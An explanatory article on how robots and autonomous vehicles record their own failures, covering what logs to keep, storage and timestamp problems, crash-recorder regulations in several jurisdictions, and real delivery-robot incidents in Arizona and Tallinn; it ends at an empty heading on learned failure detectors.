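# Recording and reviewing failures of robots and autonomous machines, and how those failures cascade

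## Why failures in the physical world are harder to record than failures in text

Physical AI, also called embodied AI, senses and acts in the world through a machine, such as a robotaxi, warehouse robot, delivery robot, drone or humanoid. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at an automotive engineering congress, describes it as AI that "can do something physical". These machines increasingly work among people, and when one fails, somebody has to find out what happened, largely from data the machine itself recorded.

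Recording failures is harder for a robot than for a chatbot or a coding agent. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call systems that do not act in the physical world "virtual AI". The inputs and outputs of these systems are mostly text, code or images, so an operator can usually keep a complete copy. A robot's output is movement, which can't itself be stored, so the operator keeps measurements of it.

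### One action, followed through the machine

Even a small wheeled robot carrying a meal along a pavement, which is about the simplest case, has many parts. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of it. The robot's sensors (cameras, perhaps radar, and encoders that count each wheel's turns) measure brightness, distance and rotation. Perception software turns those measurements into an estimate of the scene, such as a person two metres ahead moving left at walking pace, a kerb on the right, and the robot's own position on the map. Planning software uses that estimate and the delivery job to choose a path and a speed, say slowing down to pass behind the pedestrian. Control software converts the plan into motor commands and corrects them many times a second as the wheels respond.

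A separate, simpler safety layer usually runs alongside these parts and can limit the machine's speed or brake, whatever the planner has proposed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that this layer has to run on the machine itself because many collisions develop faster than a person can respond and the network may be down. It also warns that stopping is not always safe. A robot that is balancing or holding a load can do harm by freezing, and so can a delivery robot in the middle of a road.

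Two more parts of the system, the cloud service and remote assistance, are located away from the robot. The cloud service typically sends out jobs, maps and software versions. Remote assistance staff respond to the robot's requests for help or advise it, usually without driving it. A cause at fleet level may leave little trace in any one robot's sensor data. In late August 2026, several of the delivery company Coco's robots rerouted at the same moment and clogged a Chicago pavement, which the company blamed on a "deployment error", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

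Systems that run perception, planning and control as separate steps are also becoming less common. Li and colleagues describe a move towards end-to-end models, in which one network does the work of several modules and is harder to interpret. One example is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model may never produce the list of objects that a reviewer could have checked against the video.

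Faults occur in all of these parts. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) classified 885 bugs and attributed 657 of them, or 74%, to perception, physical interaction, control or simulation. The share relevant to a street accident is somewhat lower, because 230 of the 657 were simulation bugs and a robot on the street does not run the simulator. The remaining 427 are a little under half of the total.

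### Observability, incidents, near misses and silent failures

Observability is how well someone can work out a system's internal states and past behaviour from the data it emits, and more data does not always improve it. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) points out that useful logs give the values of variables, the interactions with other components and the path along which an error spread, and that a simple trace of executed steps helps much less. A log entry that reads "Stopped, 08:14:06" is a simple trace. A reviewer would also want the measured distance, the type of object and the software version behind the stop. The same study notes that developers usually add such detail only after they have run into failures, which is more harmful when the failure is a collision than when it is an ordinary software error. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and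 Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how the system functioned.

Definitions of an incident differ, which affects how many are counted. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which a deployed machine caused harm, disruption or a breach of its safety rules. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the narrower OECD definition, which covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm are called hazards. A robot that runs a red light on an empty road has broken a safety rule, so it has caused an incident in the broad sense but at most a hazard under the OECD definition.

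A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes near misses as cases in which someone detected a safety-relevant failure that had no adverse outcome. Under this description, a near miss that nobody notices is not counted.

An incident and a near miss can be seconds apart. On 22 September 2023, a Starship Technologies robot delivering food at Arizona State University came to the entrance of a parking garage. The police report by Van Buhler (2023) includes an analyst's account of footage from two fixed cameras. The robot stopped, backed up to where it had started, waited, and set off again. As a university parking employee walked behind it, it suddenly reversed and knocked her down. It drove forward several feet, then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, but stopped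 before it reached her. If the analyst's account is right, the collision was an incident and the last reversal was a near miss. According to a press summary in the AI Incident Database, however, the robot hit her a second time.

A silent failure raises no error or alarm in the system that failed. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, the company founder Barak Or (2026) defines this formally for physical actions. M is 1 if an action is acceptable given the true physical state of the world, and 0 if it is not. V is 1 if the evidence available to the system was good enough to act on, and 0 otherwise. A silent failure occurs when the system authorises the action although M = 0 or V = 0. A robot that drives on a stale map has therefore failed even if it hits nothing. Reviewers cannot work out M from the robot's log alone, because M depends on the true state of the world and the log contains only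 an estimate of that state.

### What a text agent's log can hold

A text agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools such as a browser or a code editor. The ideal record of its activity is easy to describe. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, an activity log records all of an agent's inputs and outputs. For the model, these are the prompts, any outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and planned actions, and its final actions and answers. The log should also include the inputs and outputs of each component of the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the tools and the user. Entries should carry timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and the identity of the model or component. If investigators also have the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, they have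 some hope of rerunning the episode.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that builders of agents usually keep structured logs of every model call, tool call, memory access and decision branch, with traces that link each action to whatever led to it. This takes storage and raises privacy problems, but it is possible in principle because the things to record are already data.

### What changes when the agent has wheels

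When a language model reads a web page, the text in the log is the same text that the model received. A robot's log holds measurements of the scene, taken from light and echoes, and noise, blocked views, sensor drift and delay can all make the estimated state differ from the true one. In the Arizona case, a Starship spokesperson told 404 Media, which first reported the case, that the robot hit the woman at very low speed "after detecting an oncoming vehicle". Van Buhler watched the footage and wrote that when the robot reversed into her, no vehicle was trying to enter the garage and nothing else appeared to be in front of it. Both statements could be true, because the perception software may have reported a vehicle that was not there or detected a real one that the cameras did not cover. A log line such as "vehicle detected, reversing" would fit either explanation. To choose between them,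 a reviewer needs the robot's own images from that moment, and the company told the police that any footage would take about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock.

Those images are also only part of the large, mixed set of data that a robot produces. Pepper, a humanoid robot that Winfield and colleagues use as their example, has 20 motors and 25 sensors, including four microphones and two colour cameras. Cameras produce frames, accelerometers produce small numbers at a much higher rate, and the battery needs only an occasional reading. According to *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), robotics also has no standard communication protocol, so a recorder has to accept messages in different formats and at different frequencies and convert them into a common form. Designers keep the data manageable by sampling and compressing it, which leaves gaps where a brief event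 can be lost.

Timing is part of what happened, too. A web page that loads a quarter of a second late will mostly lead a text agent to the same answer. For a moving machine the quarter of a second has a length in metres. Barak Or works through the case of a robot in a warehouse aisle, whose stopping distance is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and acting, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not proceed, however sensible the command looks. Now double the delay. The stopping distance grows to 1.25 metres, although the software has chosen exactly the same action. A log with every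 command in the right order can therefore fail to explain a collision if the delays are missing from it. Badly synchronised clocks do similar damage. If the camera's clock and the motor controller's clock disagree by a quarter of a second, the reviewer puts this robot 30 centimetres from where it really was, which may be the whole difference between braking in time and braking late.

The robot's actions also change what it measures next. After it moves, its cameras have a different view, and the people around it have moved too, partly because of the robot. The woman in Arizona told the police that she had waited for the robot to pass and then crossed behind it. Anyone who asks what would have happened if the robot had stayed put has to guess what she would have done. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the same command can have different consequences depending on the physical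 state. Reversing by half a metre is harmless on an empty pavement but could hit someone crossing behind the robot. The survey adds that an early error in a long task may become apparent only after contact, so the log has to reach back far enough to include it.

Investigators also cannot exactly repeat a failure in the physical world. On 26 October 2026, at about six in the evening, a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light and collided with a city bus. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Investigators can take another robot to that junction after dark, but they cannot reproduce that evening's traffic or the first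 robot's exact position. They also may not be able to reproduce the condition of its light sensor, which the company's chief operating officer said had not worked properly. Engineers can run the recorded data through the software again or rebuild the scene in simulation, but neither method can recover details missing from the recording.

Harm may also occur where the robot has no sensor. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes a collision in Tallinn in which the bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, leaving up to nine injured. A robot's outward-facing cameras might capture the bus, and its motion sensors the impact, but they would be unlikely to record a passenger falling in the aisle. What the robot did afterwards is in dispute. In *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, Loštšin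 (2026) reported for the Estonian public broadcaster that it left before the police arrived. Starship replied that its telemetry, the status data that a robot sends to its operator, showed the robot in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. A later Chinese report relaying a newspaper's account, IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), says the robot waited at the scene for about ten minutes before contacting the support team, which then moved it off the road. Position data should settle where the robot stood and for how long, but it can't show how many people fell.

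Winfield and colleagues present a fictional case with the same problem. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot, which should have raised the alarm, does nothing useful. Investigators extract 24 hours of data from its recorder and find dropped connections to the hub that links the devices in her home, faulty sensor readings and several spoken requests for help with the connection, but no record of the fall. Without accounts from Rose, her neighbour and the paramedics, they would conclude from the log that the robot only had a network problem.

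### How far the contrast holds

Records of text agents can also be incomplete or misleading. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, so even a complete transcript can mislead. The state of a tool may also be missing. For example, screenshots of a browser window will not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Under agreements with some approved customers, the developer normally stores nothing. *Agent System Operations* (2026) finds that observability for agents is still largely designed for monitoring, and argues for adding data from inside the model and saved checkpoints of the system's state. Coding agents come closest to that because version control can preserve each state of the files they edit, whereas the physical surroundings of a robot cannot be saved this way. But text agents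 also act on things they cannot observe. An agent that sends an email cannot see what the recipient does next, much as a delivery robot cannot see what happens inside a bus.

In one respect, robots leave better evidence than text systems do, because they carry several instruments whose readings can be checked against each other. A knock should appear in the accelerometer and the wheel counts, and perhaps on camera. The recorder that Winfield and colleagues propose would store both the commands sent to the motors and the joint positions that followed, so a reviewer could compare them. Cross-checking only works if the sources are independent, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. In Rose's flat, the fall bracelet and the room sensors both reached the robot through the same hub, which kept dropping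 out.

Unlike most failures of text agents, failures in the physical world can also have bystanders who saw what happened and cameras that recorded it. The best evidence in Arizona came from the university's cameras, and in Tallinn a camera on the bus recorded the collision. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and the bystanders and comparing their testimony with the recorded data.

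Ordinary engineering can close some of the gap. Better clocks, more storage and common formats would reduce problems with data volume and timing, and outside cameras can cover part of what the robot's sensors miss. The log also lacks the true state of the world, and nobody can repeat the scene. These problems are harder to fix, and they are why even a very good log remains one piece of evidence among several.

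Reviews of failures follow a fairly settled order. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, responders first protect people, then preserve the evidence, identify technical and organisational causes, correct the machine or the procedure, and validate the correction before the machine returns to service. Before this, someone must have chosen what to record, and someone must notice the failure. While looking for causes, reviewers have to check whether the failure spread to other machines, and they may have to report to a regulator before they finish.

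## Choosing what a machine records

Engineers choose what a machine records long before anyone knows how it will fail. They can't keep everything, because a robot with a few cameras can fill a large drive within an hour. A sensible approach is to start with the questions a reviewer will ask after an incident and work out which data would answer them.

### What each layer of data can answer

Suppose a delivery robot reverses into someone walking behind it. Raw sensor data, such as camera frames, radar returns and wheel counts, show what the robot could have detected. If the rear camera's frames show the pedestrian clearly, the fault lies in the perception software, which interprets the frames, or in a later stage. If they show only glare, the reviewer examines the camera and its position. Raw data are also the only records that engineers can run through a different version of the perception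 software.

The list of perceived objects records how the software interpreted those frames: the type, position and speed of each object, usually with a confidence score. By comparing it with the video, a reviewer can see whether the software missed the pedestrian, took a person for a bin, or put the right object in the wrong place. The list takes up little storage, since fifty objects at 100 bytes each, updated ten times a second, come to 180 megabytes an hour. It can't replace the images, because a reviewer with only the list would not know about a pedestrian the software never detected.

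A recorded plan shows what the robot was about to do, and the rejected options show why it didn't do something else. If the planner scored standing still below reversing, the reviewer examines the scoring. If standing still wasn't among the options, the problem is in the code that generates them. A planner may score hundreds of paths several times a second, so keeping the best few with their scores is a reasonable compromise. For a vision-language-action model, which may have neither an object list nor rejected paths, the nearest substitute is a record of the exact input images and instruction, the output movements and any random seed.

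Motor commands and measured wheel or joint movements are most useful when recorded together. If the software commanded a stop but the wheels kept turning, the reviewer can examine the brakes, the slope or the delay between computer and motor instead of the planner. With only the wheel data, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a bad command had caused the movement.

Entries from the safety layer show whether it braked, when, and on which sensor's reading. Without them, a reviewer can easily credit the planner with a stop that the safety layer made. The log should also show any period when the safety layer was off or had looser limits, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether it failed to act or wasn't running.

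The version numbers of a machine's software, model, map and sensor calibration take up a few hundred bytes, and a reviewer can use them to identify other machines that could fail in the same way. The machine has to store them with the event, since an overnight update may change them before anyone reviews the event.

Operator messages show whether a person contributed to the failure. If a remote assistant approved the reversing manoeuvre, the reviewer needs to know what was on the assistant's screen at the time. That picture was probably compressed and slightly delayed, so it belongs in the record too, along with its arrival time. Operator messages are often stored on the operator's servers, with timestamps from a different clock.

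### A storage budget

Cameras dominate the budget. An uncompressed 1080p colour frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 3 bytes each. Four cameras at 30 frames a second therefore produce

$$4 \times 1920 \times 1080 \times 3 \times 30 \approx 746 \text{ megabytes per second}$$

or about 2.7 terabytes an hour, which fills a 2-terabyte drive in 45 minutes. At 8 megabits a second each, the same four cameras produce 14.4 gigabytes an hour, less than the raw stream by a factor of nearly 190. A humanoid with thirty joints, each reporting position, speed and torque as 8-byte values 1,000 times a second, adds about 2.6 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video and joint data together come to 17 gigabytes an hour, and the 2-terabyte drive now lasts almost five days.

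Compression leaves about an eighth of a bit for each pixel, down from 24 bits in the raw frame. Video encoders are designed to discard what a human viewer is least likely to miss, and a dark coat against a dark hedge may be reduced to a smear. The perception software also worked from the original frames, so when engineers replay the compressed ones through new software and get a different detection, they can't be sure whether the software or the compression caused it.

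Designers can save far more storage by recording less often. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. It suggests that a slow robot might store a camera image every ten seconds or even less often. At 307,200 bytes per image, the size in its example, four cameras would need less than half a gigabyte an hour. But a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 12 metres between images.

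| What the machine keeps | Data volume | What a reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Four cameras, uncompressed | 2.7 TB an hour | Anything older than 45 minutes, on a 2 TB drive |
| Four cameras at 8 megabits a second each | 14.4 GB an hour | Faint detail, and the exact pixels that the perception software received |
| Four cameras, one still every 10 seconds | 0.44 GB an hour | Nearly all movement, and any event between two stills |
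| Thirty joints, 1,000 samples a second | 2.6 GB an hour | Everything about the surroundings |
| Thirty joints, 100 samples a second | 0.26 GB an hour | The surroundings, and the shape of any knock lasting only a few milliseconds |
| Four cameras at 8 megabits a second each, 14 seconds around a trigger | 56 MB an event | Every event that fails to set off the trigger |

Mixing these choices usually works better than picking one. A machine might keep compressed video and joint data all day and save uncompressed frames only around an event. Fourteen seconds of raw video from four cameras take up about 10 gigabytes, which is manageable if such events are rare.

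### Continuous recording, ring buffers and triggers

A machine that records continuously saves its chosen data from start-up to shutdown. This is the best way to catch a problem that develops slowly, such as a sensor that drifts over a whole shift. Continuous recording typically fails because of overload. The recorder often shares a computer with the software it is recording, and a crowded scene can make both busy at once, so data go missing when a reviewer would most want them. Recording also stops when the drive is full, possibly without an alarm.

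A ring buffer is a store of fixed size in which new data overwrite the oldest. It never runs out of room, but it can erase an event before anyone asks about it. The recorder in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues works this way. At the draft's default rates, it writes six records every ten seconds. With room for 400 records, the number in one of the draft's examples, it would begin to overwrite itself after about 11 minutes. A robot that knocked somebody over and carried on with its deliveries could therefore erase its record of the accident.

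The usual remedy is an event trigger, a condition that makes the recorder copy the buffer into permanent storage. The event data recorder (EDR) in an ordinary car keeps the last few seconds of data in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and saves that data when a crash occurs. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the US road safety regulator's rule known as Part 563, sets the trigger at a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds. The firing of an air bag or another restraint that cannot be reset also triggers a recording.

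That threshold suits collisions between cars, and it is far too high for a collision with a person. If a car of mass M hits a pedestrian of mass m at speed v, and the two then move together, the car slows by

$$\Delta v = \frac{m}{M + m}\, v$$

When a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 40 kilometres per hour, the car's speed changes by about 1.4 kilometres per hour. The car would have to be travelling at roughly 220 kilometres per hour to reach the threshold that triggers its event data recorder (EDR). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of advice to the UK government, also warns that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger an EDR. A car that stops just short of a child will not save any data either, because even hard braking, at 9 metres per second squared, reduces its speed by less than 5 kilometres per hour in 150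 milliseconds.

Regulators are trying to widen the triggers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarises a proposal to extend the UN regulation on car EDRs to collisions with vulnerable road users. A later version, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), adds rollovers and automatic emergency braking. But more sensitive triggers also produce false alarms, which use up storage. OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive if heavy vehicles are to store detailed data over several months. They have an interest in cheaper recorders, but the problem is real, because a lorry that brakes hard several times a day could overwrite its record of a real collision within weeks.

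Some events leave no physical sign in the machine. If the Tallinn bus had stopped just short of the delivery robot, its passengers might still have fallen, but the robot's accelerometer would have detected no impact at any threshold. The robot can use other triggers, such as an intervention by its safety layer, crossing a red light or a call to remote assistance, but sometimes the operator will first learn of the event when the bus company phones. The operator must then be able to lock the buffer remotely, and the buffer must be long enough to still hold the event. At 17 gigabytes an hour, a full day of recording takes about 410 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

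If the crash cuts the electricity, a buffer in volatile memory is lost unless a capacitor holds enough charge to finish the copy. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) reports that carmakers raised this problem when the US regulator lengthened the EDR's recording, because more seconds of data take longer to write and might require larger capacitors. An EDR must also store a yes-or-no entry for whether it recorded the complete file. The same entry would be useful in any robot recorder, because it lets a reviewer tell an interrupted recording from a short event.

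### Recording in ROS 2 and MCAP

ROS 2, the current version of the open-source Robot Operating System, is the closest thing robotics has to a common way of passing data between programs. Each program, or node, publishes messages on named topics, such as one for the rear camera and another for wheel speeds, and other nodes subscribe to the topics they need. The standard recording tool, rosbag2, is also a subscriber, so it stores the messages that reached it, which may differ from those that reached the robot's planner.

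Messages can be lost in several places. On a topic with "best effort" delivery, a common setting for cameras, the sender doesn't resend lost messages. With "reliable" delivery it does, but it may store only a limited number of old messages, so a slow subscriber can still miss some. The recorder holds messages in memory before writing them to disk, and may drop some when the disk can't keep up. A half-second gap in the rear camera's data could mean that the camera froze, that the network lost frames, or that the recorder lost them while the planner received every one. Counting the messages the recorder drops helps reviewers tell these causes apart.

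Rosbag2 has used the MCAP file format by default since 2023. Recording software can give each message in an MCAP file a sequence number, though the format does not require it. If the messages are numbered, a jump from 4,118 to 4,131 shows that twelve are missing. The file can also contain the definitions of its message types, so a reviewer can decode it years later without the robot's source code. MCAP groups messages into chunks and puts an index at the end of the file. If the power fails during recording, the index and the last unwritten chunk are lost, but recovery software can rebuild the index from the chunks that reached the disk.

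Events can be hard to order because one message can have three different times. MCAP stores when the recorder received the message and when the sender published it, and many ROS messages also contain the time of the measurement. For example, a robot's rear camera might capture a pedestrian at 10.000 seconds. The perception software receives the image at 10.020, and the planner sends a brake command at 10.060. The command reaches the recorder at 10.061, but the image, which is much larger, doesn't arrive until 10.090. A reviewer who sorts the file by recording time will see the brake command before the image that prompted it.

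Sorting by measurement time solves this only if the clocks agree. The Precision Time Protocol can keep clocks within about a microsecond of one another if the network hardware supports it, while ordinary network time synchronisation is typically accurate to milliseconds. MCAP's timestamps are in nanoseconds, but that resolution doesn't make the clocks accurate, so it helps to log the measured offset between them. The draft by Winfield and colleagues includes a simple form of this, in which every operational record contains both the robot's clock time and the recorder's.

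The illustrative log in the same draft happens to show how confusing a bad timestamp can be. A user's "Run" command has the same time as an earlier "Halt", 08:40:27.100, although the neighbouring entries are from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is surely a typing slip, but in a real investigation someone would have to decide whether to trust the timestamp or the position in the file, and that decision would change how long the robot was supposed to be standing still.

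### The EDR, the DSSAD and the ethical black box

Each of these recorders serves a different kind of investigation. The EDR is for crash investigators who want to know how a car moved and whether its restraints worked. Part 563 lists fifteen data elements for every car with an EDR, among them speed, accelerator position, braking, the driver's seat belt and the timing of the front air bags. It excludes audio and video. Its definitions assume a human driver. Brake status means whether someone pressed the pedal, and throttle means the acceleration the driver requested, so when software is driving, neither field has to show what the software commanded.

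Under the original rule, a car's event data recorder stores speed, throttle and braking twice a second for the last 5 seconds before a crash. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 7 metres between samples. A study for NHTSA, the US regulator, found that 5 seconds was often too short to include the critical manoeuvre in crashes at junctions or off the road, and the agency has settled on 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The rule still allows a sample labelled "one second before the crash" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, in which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 15 metres.

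The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) stores time-stamped flags that show whether the software or a person was driving, which an EDR was not designed to do. According to Chen and Hynd, the main flags record whether the automated system was in control, when it asked a person to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre or moved to a minimal risk condition, and when it detected a collision or a severe failure. In Britain, a flag of this kind can determine whether the company behind the system or the person in the car is legally liable. Flags alone don't show why the system acted as it did, so newer designs add time-series data around a trigger. These data include the vehicle's motion and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

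The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an ambitious version that would also record the internal state of a robot's "ethical governor", a component that checks actions against ethical rules. The paper leaves open which data the box should store, how often and for how long. The 2022 draft proposes answers for social robots, which interact directly with people. It includes fields for each motor's demanded and actual positions, touch, infrared and motion sensor data, sound, images, battery level, wireless signal and user commands. Another field holds a numeric code for the robot's decision and, if available, a reason. In one example, a small wheeled robot stores the code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect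 the robot's behaviour.

| | EDR (US Part 563) | DSSAD (UN rules) | Ethical black box (2022 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | A speed change of 8 km/h within 150 ms, or a restraint firing | Each listed occurrence, plus triggers such as a collision in newer rules | None needed, as it records continuously |
| Main fields | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belts, air bags, crash severity | System on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, failures | Sensors, motor demands and positions, images, user commands, decisions |
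| Rate | 2 samples a second before the crash, rising to 10; 100 a second for the change in speed during it | One entry for each occurrence | Motors and sensors every 2 seconds, images every 10 |
| Duration | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20, and about a quarter of a second after it starts | Months of flags, with seconds of detail around a trigger | As long as the memory allows, then overwrites the oldest data |

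The ethical black box comes closest to covering the layers a reviewer needs, but a robot could comply with the draft and still store very little. In the operational records, every sensor, motor and decision field is optional. The robot's version number is optional too, and the draft has no dedicated field for a model or map version, although manufacturers can add their own fields. The default recording rates are also too low for collisions. The warehouse robot in Barak Or's example takes one second to stop, including its reaction delay, so its whole emergency stop could fall between two entries. Designers should choose much higher rates for any machine that moves among people.

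### What the law requires at the end of 2026

In the United States, Part 563 specifies what an EDR must record but does not require carmakers to fit one, though a road safety group told NHTSA that more than 99% of vehicles already have one. The rule covers light vehicles up to 3,855 kilograms. In May 2026 NHTSA delayed the longer recording, which was due to apply to all new vehicles with EDRs from September 2027. It now applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's production from September 2028 and to all of it from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. A committee of the engineering body IEEE had urged NHTSA to keep the 2027 date and adopt a DSSAD standard, but the final rule only changes the timetable and adds progress reports.

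California's Vehicle Code goes further for automated vehicles, requiring a separate mechanism that stores the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This is much closer to what a reviewer needs, but the requirement still applies only when there is a collision.

The UN's vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement, to which the United States is not a party. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway-type road while a driver stays ready to take over. The car's data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) must store an entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision or severe failure. Later amendments added lane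 changes, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023) describes a clarification that the flag marks the moment the system abandons a lane change. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where applicable, a reason, and must be traceable to a software version. The time need only be accurate to within a second, which is enough to establish whether the driver or the system was driving but too coarse for reconstructing a collision.

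The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a broader regulation, covering fully driverless vehicles, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported that these vehicles must have a DSSAD and expected the rules to take effect in about a month. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft, numbered 185, went out to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to respond. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected.

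Regulation 185 also closes one of the EDR's largest gaps, the lack of images. A correction listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The recording specifications changed again in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the 7 seconds should be checked against the final text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to store DSSAD data on or off the vehicle. Storing the data off the vehicle protects it from fire or theft, but the record then depends on a network connection that may fail in the same incident.

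China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which sets requirements for what a DSSAD records, how it stores the data, how investigators read them and how well the device survives a crash. The standard took effect on 1 January 2026, starting with newly approved vehicle types.

The European Union makes EDRs compulsory in new cars and applies the UN's technical rules for them. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, help reviewers by requiring the EDR to record any fault that stopped a sensor from working. They leave out the date, time and location of the crash and any information about the driver. This protects privacy, but an investigator has to use other evidence to connect a recording with a crash.

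The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves type-approved road vehicles to vehicle law, which is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account later. For the high-risk systems it does cover, Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the user monitor operation. It sets no sampling rate, duration or list of sensors, so a manufacturer could log every decision and still keep no images. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone uses in its list of high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI safety components in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a manufacturer has to check the amended text before relying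 on either date.

The vehicle rules do not cover warehouse robots, humanoids or most pavement delivery robots. In the EU, the main recording duty for these machines will come from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to allow a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, available for five years after each upload. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for one year. The wording leaves unclear whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation limits the purpose of both logs to proving conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision gives an injured pedestrian no right to see them.

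## Noticing that a failure has happened

A recorder that overwrites old data, or saves data only around a trigger, helps a reviewer only if somebody notices the failure in time. People often don't notice in time, so they never start a review.

One reason a failure can go unnoticed is that the machine reports success. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows simulated robot arms that miss an object and carry on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. Software that marks a job as finished when the last movement ends would log these attempts as completed.

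A worker may also clear a fault without writing anything down. If a warehouse robot freezes with a box half off the shelf, someone may push the box back, restart the robot and return to work. The log then shows a shutdown and a normal start, with no record of the box. Designers can require workers to give a one-tap reason before the robot restarts, and have the robot compare its position and load before and after the shutdown. A near miss may leave no trace, as when a delivery robot passes ten centimetres behind a child but touches nothing and arrives on time.

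The missed grasp and the near miss are both silent failures under Or's definition, because the system authorised an action that was unacceptable or rested on weak evidence. Software can test the evidence before the robot moves, for instance by checking how old the map is. Finding out whether the action was acceptable takes another measurement, such as the reading from a scale under the parcel, or a person who saw what happened.

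In an example from Or, a stale map can get past several safeguards. The planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle that looks clear on the map. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because driving to a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as correct. The model's confidence doesn't protect against the error either, because an action can follow logically from a wrong map.

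### Fixed limits and checks on the result

The simplest detector compares one measurement, such as force, speed or distance, with a fixed limit. The software reads the sensor many times a second and raises an alarm when the reading stays beyond the limit for a few samples, so that one noisy reading doesn't stop the robot. A force limit can catch a jammed gripper, and a speed limit can catch a runaway wheel.

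Fixed limits are fast and easy to test, but a robot can fail without exceeding any of them, for example by putting the wrong medicine on a tray. Checking a distance limit also depends on the robot's estimate of the distance, which may be wrong. Or's remedy is to subtract the uncertainty from the estimate first. If a robot's map shows 1.3 metres of clear floor but could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the robot should count on only 0.8 metres.

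A result check measures whether the world changed as intended. After a grasp, the software can read how far the gripper closed. If the fingers met, the gripper is empty. After a delivery, the software can compare the robot's weight with its weight before the delivery. These checks catch many false reports of success, but engineers have to write one for every kind of task. Each check also needs a different sensor from the one that guided the action. If a robot put a parcel on the wrong shelf because its camera was badly calibrated, a check using the same camera may well confirm that the parcel is in the right place.

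### Detectors that learn what failure looks like

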